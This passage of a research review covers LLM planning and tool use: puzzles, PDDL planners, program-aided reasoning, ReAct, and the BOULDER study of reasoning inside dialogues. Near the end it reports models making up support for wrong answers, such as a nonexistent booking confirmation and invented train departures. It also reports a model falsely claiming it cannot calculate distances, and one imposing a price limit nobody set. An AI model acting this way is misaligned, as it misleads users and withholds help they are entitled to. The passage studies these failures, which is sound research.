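The chance of completing the task is this number raised to the power of the number of moves. With p at 99.9 per cent, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of a million correct moves, a lead of two gives about 35 per cent, and a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which requires at least three million calls. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per move.

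Voting works only if separate replies rarely make the same mistake. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same step wrong both times. The system threw away any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose to about one in ten once a reply passed 700 tokens. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

Su's models failed at eight disks or fewer, while Meyerson's system succeeded at 20. Voting explains part of the difference, as do the short context and the strategy in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing execution. People had supplied the plan and divided it into steps, so the result shows that a system can carry out a long series of simple steps without error, but not whether the model could have found the plan.

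Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, reached a similar conclusion by training small transformers from scratch. Their network runs in a loop with an external memory and reads only the section it needs next. It solved more than 99 per cent of new Blocksworld problems. A version whose memory is a stack, with only the top entry readable, solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to 20 disks. They argue that old, irrelevant text in the context raises the chance of a mistake at every step. But here too the training data spelled out the procedure.

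### The 8-puzzle

The 8-puzzle is a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Moving one tile into place often pushes another out of place, and the puzzle can't be solved by following a short rule like the one for the Tower of Hanoi. The hardest starting positions need 31 moves.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B without tools on 50 random sliding-tile puzzles, ten from each of five difficulty bands based on the length of the shortest solution. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30 per cent when the prompt included examples of a systematic search. Gemini solved one puzzle and Llama none. Both failed mostly by making impossible moves, such as sliding a tile that was not next to the gap. Puzzles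 with longer solutions were not always harder for the models, which suggests that many of the failures came from losing track of the board.

The researchers then let the models retry up to three times from the last valid position, telling them what had gone wrong and how long the shortest remaining solution was. This raised GPT-5-Thinking's success rate to 68 per cent. On average, each solved puzzle took it 24 minutes, 75,000 tokens and about 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

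In the last condition, the software gave the model the current board, its previous move and a list of the valid moves at every turn. The model only had to choose a move, which the software then made. None of the four models solved any puzzles. All 50 of GPT-5-Thinking's attempts ended when it returned to an earlier position, as did 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. GPT-5 mini mostly kept going until it reached the limit of 50 moves, by which time it was only about six moves closer to the goal.

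Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they don't have to track the board. Some of the failure is the models' own, since the prompt told them not to undo their last move. But the set-up also made planning unusually hard. The model had to reply with a single number, and any reasoning behind that choice was left out of the next call. It had to start planning again at every move, and it could not see which earlier positions to avoid. The score of zero measures how well a model can pick one move at a time, given only the current position and no earlier plan.

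### Against the best planners

Corrêa and colleagues ran the broadest recent test. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks are far harder than PlanBench's, and the largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan.

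They ran three classical planners for comparison, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. The researchers also made a scrambled version of every task by replacing the names of all actions, facts and objects with random strings. This makes no difference to a planner, which never uses the meaning of a name. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

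| System | Ordinary names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of the planners, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mainly to training in reasoning. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't measure how much the reasoning trace itself contributes. Stronger models have come out since Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these totals probably understate what current models can do.

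The lead over the planners is not the same everywhere.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 |
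| Spanner (collecting spanners, tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 |

The models did best where a plan repeats the same few actions many times, as in Childsnack and Spanner. They fell well behind in Rovers and Sokoban. In Blocksworld, Gemini often took every tower apart and rebuilt them from the table, the same general method that Stechly and colleagues had to spell out for GPT-4 in 2024.

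Every model solved fewer tasks when the names were scrambled, but the newest had the smallest drop. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41 per cent fewer, GPT-5 26 per cent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 per cent fewer. Debnath and colleagues also found a drop when they gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with the ordinary names to 40 per cent with all of them changed, because the model wrote more malformed and impossible actions.

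A model might still recognise a familiar puzzle behind the random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. It never identified the other four domains, yet it lost only seven tasks in total across them, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

Several plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for the lift task. Because errors add up quickly, this is strong evidence that a reasoning model can apply a procedure reliably over many steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens when the names were scrambled, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536.

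The language models need far more computing resources than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically took only seconds per task. DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. The researchers also tested only satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts. Classical planners are still far better when the task demands a shortest plan, and some can guarantee that no shorter one exists, which a language model can't.

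### Why the two results don't conflict

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, so newer models don't fully explain the difference in results. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one 8-puzzle out of 50 on the first attempt, and 161 of Corrêa's 360 tasks.

The kind of problem is part of the explanation. In many of Corrêa's domains, a simple routine gives a valid, if long, plan, and the model can work through that routine in its trace. No routine that simple solves the 8-puzzle, where progress on one tile can undo progress on another. The closest match in Corrêa's test is Sokoban, where a badly placed box can block the way. GPT-5 solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks (33 per cent), close to GPT-5-Thinking's 30 per cent on the 8-puzzle. The comparison is only rough because the tasks differ so much in size.

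The scoring rules also differed. VAL accepts a plan that passes through the same state twice, as long as it reaches the goal, but Schepanowski and Ling counted any repeated position as a failure, even if the remaining moves might have solved the puzzle.

The condition in which no model solved any puzzle differs even more from Corrêa's test. In that condition, the model chose one move per call and kept no plan between calls, while Corrêa's models could write a trace of tens of thousands of tokens and then copy out a finished plan. A model that needs its trace to plan can therefore do well in Corrêa's test and score zero in that condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in Corrêa's test, came out after the 8-puzzle study, so that study can't show how it would do on the 8-puzzle.

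## Experiments that hand the computation to a tool

In many of the failures described so far, a model knew a suitable method but made mistakes carrying it out, such as losing track of a disk, making an impossible move or adding wrongly. An ordinary computer program doesn't make such mistakes, and Lawsen's small test with the Tower of Hanoi suggested that models can often write a correct program for a puzzle they fail to work through themselves. Researchers have designed several ways to hand the computation to a tool, which differ in how much of the work they move out of the model.

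### One problem, four designs

A bakery bakes 200 loaves. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 that it could not sell. The bakery now has 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74 loaves. The problem comes from *PAL* (2022) by Gao, Madaan and colleagues, who had the model write a short program in place of a solution:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
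```

Python runs the four lines and returns 74, so the model never works out the total itself. Three other designs would handle the bakery problem differently.

- A model can write an ordinary sentence and break off for a calculator. It writes "The bakery has", then `Calculator(200 - 93 - 39 + 6)`. The software inserts 74, and the model finishes the sentence.
- A model can alternate between reasoning and actions. This suits a version of the problem that leaves out the number of returned loaves. The model writes that it needs this number, searches the bakery's records, reads the result and then works out the total.
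- A model can translate a task for a classical planner. This suits a different question about the bakery, such as which trips a van should make to collect unsold loaves from five shops. The model describes the shops, roads and goal in PDDL, and the planner finds the trips.

### Programs in place of solutions

Gao and colleagues tested their method on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code. They used GSM8K and a harder version that replaced one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits.

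| Method | GSM8K | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Chain of thought | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program run by Python | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Writing a program did modestly better than chain-of-thought prompting on the ordinary questions and much better on the hard ones. To find out why, Gao and colleagues compared the chains of thought for 25 questions with and without the large number. For 16 of the questions the reasoning was nearly identical, so the model had usually understood the question but got the arithmetic wrong.

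Adding a calculator to a chain of thought raised Codex's score on GSM8K by 2.3 points, while having the model write a program raised it by 6.4. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which developed almost the same method at the same time, suggests that the calculator misses many calculations because it corrects a finished text in a rigid way. A program can also repeat a step any number of times with a short loop, while a model that writes out every repetition risks a mistake in each one.

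Across eight question sets, Chen and colleagues found an average gain of about 12 points over chain-of-thought prompting. The gain was largest on questions about financial reports, where the numbers often run into millions. On one of these sets, accuracy rose from 40.4 to 64.5 per cent for Codex and from 58.2 to 74.0 per cent for GPT-4, the stronger model.

The way the model writes the program affects its accuracy, although Python can run every version. Codex scored 71.6 per cent on GSM8K when it wrote step-by-step lines with meaningful variable names, 60.2 per cent when the names were replaced by a, b and c, and 45.8 per cent when it had to write a single equation. Wei and colleagues had seen the same weakness when they asked a model for only an equation. The lines of a program therefore seem to help the model in the way a written reasoning trace does, even before the program is run.

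The method needs a model that can write code. Gao and colleagues found that text-davinci-001, an early GPT-3 model with weak coding ability, did better with a chain of thought than with this method.

### Learning when to call a tool

In both of these methods, the researchers decided that the model should write a program. Schick and colleagues instead wanted the model to learn to decide whether a tool would help, without people labelling thousands of examples. They trained Toolformer in four steps.

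1. The model reads ordinary web text and, following a few examples, suggests places for a tool call and writes the calls.
2. The software runs the calls and collects the results.
3. A filter keeps only the calls whose results make the next few words easier to predict.
4. The model trains further on the same text with the surviving calls inserted.

The filter keeps a call if its result improves the model's prediction of the next five tokens by at least a threshold τ, that is, if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. L⁺ is the model's loss on those tokens when it sees the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with the call alone. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", the result 0.29 makes "29%" much easier to predict, so a call that divides 400 by 1,400 would probably be kept.

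The resulting model has 6.7 billion parameters. On three sets of statements with a missing fact, it beat the best version of the same model without tools by 11.7, 5.2 and 18.6 points. It also beat GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger. It called the question-answering tool for 98.1 per cent of the statements.

Schick and colleagues partly controlled when the model called a tool. They started a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely, even if it wasn't the most likely. They also allowed only one call per question, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly. No call could therefore use the result of another, so these experiments provide little evidence about problems whose steps depend on earlier results.

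### Alternating reasoning and actions

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined chain-of-thought reasoning with repeated tool use. The model writes a thought and then an action, and the software adds the action's result, called an observation, to the context. This cycle repeats until the model gives an answer. For factual questions, the model had three actions: opening a Wikipedia article, finding the next sentence that contained a given phrase, and finishing with an answer.

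With the largest PaLM model, ReAct scored 60.9 per cent on a test of judging whether claims are true, against 56.3 for chain-of-thought prompting. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, ReAct scored lower, at 27.4 per cent against 29.4. Combining the two methods worked best. The HotpotQA score rose to 35.1 per cent when the system tried ReAct first and, if that produced no answer within seven steps, took the most common answer from 21 chains of thought.

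Yao and colleagues read 50 failed attempts at HotpotQA by chain-of-thought prompting and 50 by ReAct. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56 per cent of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47 per cent of ReAct's failures, compared with 16 per cent for chain of thought. ReAct's searches supplied facts, but its fixed cycle seems to have made it harder for the model to reason about them.

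ReAct's results were stronger in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With one or two examples in the prompt, the model's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained specifically for the game. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this success to the examples' close resemblance to the test tasks, rather than to the alternation of thoughts and actions or the content of the thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, hurt the model's performance. Stechly and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about chain-of-thought examples in Blocksworld.

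### Translating a task for a planner

*LLM+P* (2023) gave the search to a classical planner. The model turned a plain-language description into PDDL, the planner solved it, and the model translated the plan back. On a set of robot planning tasks, this produced shortest plans for most problems, while models working alone mostly failed to produce any valid plan. The method relied on people to supply the domain file, and the model wrote only the task file.

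Models can now plan much better on their own, as the previous section showed, but in those tests the PDDL files already existed. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested the harder case where the model must write both files from an ordinary description. The system can write and edit the files, check them for formal errors, and run a planner, in a loop of up to 50 rounds. It can also ask a second copy of the model, which sees the original description but not the files, whether the plan makes sense.

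The researchers gave DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model, 106 problems from four domains and ran each resulting plan in a simulator. They compared their system with their own adaptations of two earlier translators and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model wrote the plan directly.

| Method | Invalid files | No plan found | Plan fails | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
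| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| VML_PDDL | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 |
| Chain of thought, no planner | – | – | 27 | 79 |

A planner therefore helped only when the translation was good, and the earlier translators did worse than the same model planning by itself. The chain of thought slightly outperformed PDDLCoder in one domain, moving coloured rings between pegs, but it produced no working plans for problems with more than 100 objects. PDDLCoder led overall, but it read about 70 times as many tokens per problem as the chain of thought and wrote more than four times as many. Laule and colleagues ran each problem only once per method.

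### The code or its execution

Replacing a chain of thought with a program changes both the language the model writes in and what carries out the steps, so comparing the two methods doesn't show which change matters.

Gao and colleagues tried to separate the effect of writing a program from the effect of running it. When Codex wrote a program and gave the result itself, it scored 23.2 per cent on GSM8K, against 72.0 when Python ran the program. But the prompt seems to have made Codex give the answer right after the program, without working through the lines. That is close to answering directly, on which Codex scored 19.7 per cent.

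Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, designed a fairer test. Each model solved the same problems in words without code, and also by writing a program and working through it in words. Python then ran the same program. Comparing the first two results isolates the effect of using code instead of words, and comparing the last two isolates the effect of having Python execute the program instead of the model.

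The experiment used 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, finding routes through networks and scheduling. Each of six models attempted every problem three times, which gives 20,034 comparisons. The models were Codestral, Mixtral 8x22B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini. The table groups the tasks by how fast the work required grows with the size of the problem, n.

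| Tasks | Problems | Words | Code simulated by the model | Same code run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (3 tasks) | 180 | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search (1) | 35 | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Work grows with n (4) | 135 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Work grows with n² (16) | 297 | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| NP-hard, with no known fast method (6) | 360 | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
| Other tasks (10) | 106 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
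| All | 1,113 | 17.21% | 17.37% | 48.84% |

Writing in code made almost no difference by itself. Words and simulated code differed by 0.15 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.30 to 0.61). Running the code added 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71), and all six models did much better with Python.

The gap also grew with difficulty. Tong and colleagues made many of the tasks harder, for example by using longer numbers in arithmetic or more constraints in an optimisation problem. Accuracy fell for the two methods in which the model carried out the steps, but stayed much higher with Python.

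The last two methods share a program, so their results can be compared problem by problem. In 33.08 per cent of cases, Python got the right answer and the model's simulation did not. The reverse happened in 1.61 per cent, and the difference is the 31.47-point gain. These figures also imply that the model got the right result from only about a third of correct programs. When Python's result was wrong, the model's simulation was right in about 3 per cent of cases. Even that share may overstate how well models correct faulty code, because a model can ignore its program and solve the problem another way.

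All three methods scored zero on ten of the tasks, so those tasks don't explain the gap between the methods. The ten include sorting, which takes one line of Python, so the zeros may come from how the tasks were worded or graded.

The results on the NP-hard tasks should be read with more caution because they show the largest gap. The Python programs could call PuLP and SciPy, libraries with ready-made methods for solving optimisation problems. A program that calls one can be a few lines long, but a model simulating it would have to do all the library's work itself. In such cases the comparison measures the benefit of the library as well as that of reliable execution.

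Tong and colleagues also tested whether programs leave out anything useful that reasoning in words contains. They had models translate their programs into sentences, then asked models to answer from either these translations or the original reasoning. Across three models, the difference in accuracy was not significant. In a closer look at Claude Haiku 4.5, however, accuracy was 4.5 to 13.3 points lower with the translations at every setting. Their mathematical argument also suggests equal accuracy, but it assumes that words differ from code only in extra phrasing that has no bearing on the answer, which is most of what it is meant to show.

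The main experiment is limited because its six models are small or old, every reply had to follow a fixed structure, and every task has a single answer that software can check. Tong and colleagues therefore ran two stronger models on 350 of the problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6 per cent in words, 41.4 with simulated code and 54.0 with Python. This was the same pattern as in the main experiment, but the gain from Python was only about 12 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7, 73.4 and 77.5 per cent, but these figures cover 330, 158 and 138 problems respectively, so they can't be compared directly. Models that carry out steps more reliably have less to gain from Python on problems of a given size.

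### What a tool adds in theory

Transformers with enough written steps can solve any problem in P, but Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give two reasons why a tool can still help even a better model.

One proof concerns a random function that a tool can look up but a model can only guess. If the function's output is m bits long, a guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so for large enough m the model with the tool can produce solutions that the model without it will practically never write. The proof applies to tools that hold information the model lacks. It doesn't cover a calculator, because the model could in principle do the same sums itself.

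A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens to write, and the same few dozen would do for a billion. Doing the check in words takes some text for every number. Any limit on the length of a reply therefore rules out some procedures in words that remain possible in code. A model without a tool may still find a shortcut, such as a formula that makes the search unnecessary.

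Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python on competition mathematics. They gave the model 256 attempts with code and 256 without at each of 512 very hard problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 15.4 per cent of the problems only with code and 1.8 per cent only without it. The model without code appears to have been the original Qwen3-8B, so some of the difference may come from the extra training.

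The gain was not limited to problems that need a lot of calculation. A second model rated each problem by how far a standard algorithm would solve it. Even on the least algorithmic problems, the model with code solved about 9 per cent more. Reading the solutions, Lin and Xu found three ways in which the model used Python:

- It reasoned its way to a form of the problem that a computer can search. In a geometry problem, it derived an equation in words and then used code to test every pair of whole numbers that might satisfy it.
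- It used code to explore. In one problem it found a candidate value, √3, from a simple case, tested the value numerically on other cases, and then looked for a proof.
- It handed over long calculations once it knew how to solve the problem.

The first two only partly resemble what Tong and colleagues measured. In their test the model wrote one program and did not receive the result, whereas here it could change its approach after each run.

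A tool can also help without calculating anything. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studied state-space models, an alternative to transformers. A transformer can use every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long texts, whereas a state-space model compresses everything it has processed into a memory of fixed size. That memory has a limited number of possible states, so it can't distinguish between all the possible answers once there are enough of them. The paper proved that written reasoning doesn't remove this limit, because the model's trace has to pass through the same memory. A single tool call doesn't remove it either.

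Malach and colleagues gave models a pointer that they could call repeatedly to move one place left or right in the text and read the token there. To add two numbers, the model fetches one digit at a time, as a person does on paper, and does the adding itself. They trained small models from scratch to follow this procedure on numbers of up to five digits. Mamba, a state-space model, then added 1,000-digit numbers without a mistake, while a transformer trained in the same way failed on numbers longer than those in its training.

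The results on the Tower of Hanoi were weaker. After training on puzzles with up to eight disks, the best of ten Mamba models solved 49 per cent of those with 12. All of these models learned from complete examples of the right procedure, so the experiment shows that a memory tool lets a model extend a method it has been taught, but not that the model would discover the method.

### Problems stated wrongly

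When Gao and colleagues gave the bakery problem to a model that reasoned in words, it subtracted the six returned loaves instead of adding them and answered 62. Its arithmetic was correct, so Python would also have output 62 if the model had written the same reasoning as a program.

Tong and colleagues sorted the cases in which running the program did not give the right answer. In 70.4 per cent of them, the program ran normally but returned a wrong result. Another 11.6 per cent crashed, 9.3 per cent were not valid Python, and 8.7 per cent took too long. Chen and colleagues had earlier examined 198 failures on questions about financial tables. The program used the wrong values in 47 per cent of them, the wrong logic in 33 per cent, and both in 15 per cent.

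Crashes and invalid code produce an error message, which a model can use to try again. Laule and colleagues' system ended with invalid files for 12 of the 106 problems when it had no feedback tools, and for none with the tools.

A program can also run without an error and return a wrong answer. In the ring puzzle, the model's PDDL files often allowed the robot to take a ring from underneath another one, and the planner produced plans that did so. Asking a second copy of the model to compare the plan with the original description caught many of these cases. Without that check, the success rate on the ring puzzle fell from 93.3 to 40 per cent. How well the check works depends on the model. With Gemma 4 31B, 29.2 per cent of all the plans failed in the simulator, against 8.5 per cent with DeepSeek v4 Flash, and Laule and colleagues found that Gemma often missed the faults.

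### Calls not made and results not used

A model also has to identify when a tool would help. Chen and colleagues found that a model asked for a program without being shown an example sometimes wrote its reasoning in the program's comments, which Python ignores, so they made the symbol that starts a comment less likely. In 2025, Lin and Xu found a similar tendency to reason without code. On one hard competition problem, 4 of their model's 16 attempts used no code, and across the competition the model typically wrote about 4,000 tokens before its first tool call.

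They then changed the training to reward early calls in correct solutions. The first call came earlier, at about 1,000 tokens, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On the hard problem, all 16 attempts now used code. Overall accuracy didn't change, which suggests that many of the extra calls were unnecessary, or at least replaced reasoning that had worked equally well. Unneeded tools can even do harm. The next section describes dialogues in which tool descriptions alone lowered accuracy.

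The model still has to use the tool's result. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program calculates that two trains will meet after 2.05 hours, but the answer has to be a clock time. Adding 2.05 hours to 11 a.m. gives 1:03 p.m., but a model that misreads 2.05 hours as 2 hours and 5 minutes would answer 1:05.

Some models don't act on the results a tool returns. Many of the ReAct failures that Yao and colleagues classed as reasoning errors were loops, in which the model repeated its earlier thoughts and actions regardless of what the search had returned. A further 23 per cent of failures followed a search that found nothing useful, after which the model struggled to change direction. Some recent models still loop. In Laule and colleagues' tests, GLM 4.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout often resubmitted the same invalid edit until they ran out of rounds, although the checker rejected it each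 time. Llama 4 Scout produced valid files for only 7 of the 106 problems.

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, compared how stronger and weaker models use Python. The stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the goal. Breaking problems into parts didn't distinguish the two groups, because nearly all the models did it.

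The researchers then tried to produce these habits deliberately. When a model was about to stop reasoning, they inserted a word such as "wait" to make it continue. This improved results on mathematics, ordering and optimisation, but had mixed effects on spatial, logical and search problems. Adding the habits to the training material helped two of the three models. Qwen2.5-7B's larger gain, 10.7 per cent, came during reinforcement learning, while Qwen3-8B did worse than with ordinary training.

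## The same problem asked alone and inside a dialogue

Nearly all the experiments so far gave the model a complete problem in a single message. To measure what a conversation changes, researchers use a paired design, asking the same question about the same data once as a stand-alone task and once as the last message of a conversation. Because the problem is the same, any difference in the scores must come from how they presented it, not from one set of problems being harder.

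Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) used this design in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* to build a test called BOULDER. Its questions are ones people might ask a travel assistant in Cambridge, and its data come from an existing database of local trains, hotels, restaurants and attractions.

### The last train before sunset

In one task, the user wants the last train that arrives before sunset. In one example, the sun sets at 16:07, and these are the first trains on the list.

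| Train | Arrives in Cambridge | Before sunset? |
|---|---|---|
| TR9225 | 12:54 | Yes |
| TR8882 | 13:54 | Yes |
| TR9758 | 14:54 | Yes |
| TR2361 | 15:54 | Yes |
| TR1575 | 16:54 | No |
| TR5424 | 17:54 | No |

The right train is TR2361, which leaves at 14:09. In the stand-alone version, the model receives one message with the sunset time, the list of trains and the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked each arrival as before or after 16:07 and answered 14:09.

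In the dialogue version, the model first reads instructions to act as a friendly travel assistant that can help with four kinds of request and call seven tools for searching and booking. The user asks for trains, a search returns the same list, and the assistant asks how to narrow it down. The user then asks for the last train before sunset. Kartáč and colleagues scripted everything up to that point, so the model writes only the final reply, and none of the tools can work out the answer for it.

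This time Claude recommended the 11:09, which arrives at 12:54. It stated the sunset time correctly, then wrote that the next train, due at 13:54, would arrive after sunset.

### Eight tasks and eight models

BOULDER has eight tasks with 100 examples each. The table gives the average score of the eight models on each task, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Alone | In dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Total price of train tickets for a group, with discounts | 0.84 | 0.50 |
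| Total price of a hotel stay for a group | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Last train before sunset | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Average time between trains | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Restaurants open for a whole period | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Distance between a hotel and a restaurant | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Whether one place is north, south, east or west of another | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Shortest walking route between several places | 0.78 | 0.32 |

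For most tasks the score is the share of right answers. For distances and train intervals, Kartáč and colleagues scored answers by the size of the error, so an answer that is 500 metres or five minutes off earns half marks. For restaurants, they counted how many of the places a model named were open, so leaving out an open restaurant didn't lower the score. Another language model extracted the answers from the replies. The researchers checked 5,760 of these extractions by hand, found at least 95 per cent of them correct on nearly every task, and adjusted the scores for the remaining errors.

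Averaged over the tasks, every model did worse in dialogue.

| Model | Alone | In dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Command A 111B | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

Most of the models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 on problems asked alone. Gemini did worse because it often wrote Python code instead of an answer, and the paper's summary gives it an even lower score, slightly above 0.70. The drop in dialogue varied a lot between tasks. Claude scored about the same on ticket prices in dialogue as alone (0.95 against 0.96), but its score on distances fell from 1.00 to 0.40.

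### Which parts of the dialogue matter

The dialogue version differs from the stand-alone one in several ways, so Kartáč and colleagues also varied these differences separately. The table shows the average scores of the smallest model and the model that did best in dialogue.

| Version | Qwen3 4B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone task | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Stand-alone task with the assistant role added | 0.78 | 0.91 |
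| Stand-alone task spread over several turns | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Full dialogue | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Dialogue without tools | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Dialogue without tools, merged into one message | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Dialogue with an instruction to think longer | 0.54 | 0.83 |

**Several turns.** Spreading the stand-alone task over a few turns lowered the scores, and merging the user's messages into one raised them. The researchers consider this the most important factor. Much of Claude's fall came from one task, opening hours, where its score dropped from 1.00 to 0.25 when the task was spread over several turns. It scored 0.93 on the same task in the full dialogue, so something peculiar to the several-turn version may be responsible. Merging the messages did not always help. Without tools, Claude found the shortest walking route 58 per cent of the time in a conversation and 33 per cent when everything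 came in one message.

**The assistant role.** Adding two sentences to the stand-alone task, which told the model it was a travel assistant and asked for a friendly and polite tone, lowered performance for about half of the models. Most of Qwen3 4B's drop was on the sunset task, where its score fell from 0.95 to 0.29. The role could also make replies much shorter, though neither sentence mentioned length.

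Removing the tools and putting the search results in the instructions often helped, though not enough to close the gap. Tool descriptions may do harm because the model has to decide between replying and calling a tool, or because they make the text longer. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Removing only the tools and instructions that a task didn't need helped some models and hurt others.

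The researchers told the models to take more time to think when an answer required reasoning. Some models improved, but a large gap remained, and their replies did not get longer. DeepSeek V3.2's score on the sunset task fell from 0.81 to 0.26. Unlike the successful prompts in earlier sections, the instruction did not tell the models to write out their steps before answering, so more explicit wording might have worked better.

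The researchers also tried limiting replies in the dialogue to two short sentences. The models scored only slightly lower than in the ordinary dialogue, where their replies were already short.

### Answering first and justifying afterwards

To see what went wrong, Kartáč and colleagues read cases where a model had solved a problem asked alone but failed on it in dialogue. The models usually worked through the problem in writing when it was asked alone, but in dialogue four of the eight often gave the answer first and explained it afterwards.

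In one example, six people want to stay at a hotel for two nights. Two of them take single rooms at £40 a night and four share two double rooms at £75 a night. One of the people sharing arrives a day late, which doesn't change the price because the other person needs the room anyway. The total is 2 × 2 × £40 + 2 × 2 × £75 = £460, and Qwen3 30B got this right when given the problem alone. In the dialogue, it first gave the total as £330, then listed charges that came to £305. It noted the mismatch but kept £330, citing a booking confirmation that didn't exist.

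In another dialogue, trains ran every 60 minutes. The same model answered that they ran every 30 minutes and then listed the departures, inventing every second one to match that interval.

Wei and colleagues' experiments showed that reasoning written after the answer doesn't help, so a reply that opens with a price is in effect a direct answer. The two settings BOULDER compares therefore differ in more than their wording. Models mostly write out their steps before answering when the problem is asked alone, but often don't when it is asked inside a dialogue.

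Other failures had less to do with the order of the reply:

- Some models avoided the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash said that it could not calculate distances, and DeepSeek V3.2 asked which hotel the user was staying in when the conversation had already made this clear.
- Some guessed from clues that looked relevant. Qwen3 4B decided that one place could not be south of another because both were in the east of the city. Mistral Small answered nearly every question about directions with "Yes, it is."
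- Some used the right numbers and reversed a rule. DeepSeek V3.2 applied a 60 per cent discount to a £28.70 ticket by multiplying by 0.6, which gives £17.22 instead of £11.48.
- Some changed the user's conditions. Qwen3 30B left restaurants off its list because of a price limit that nobody had set.

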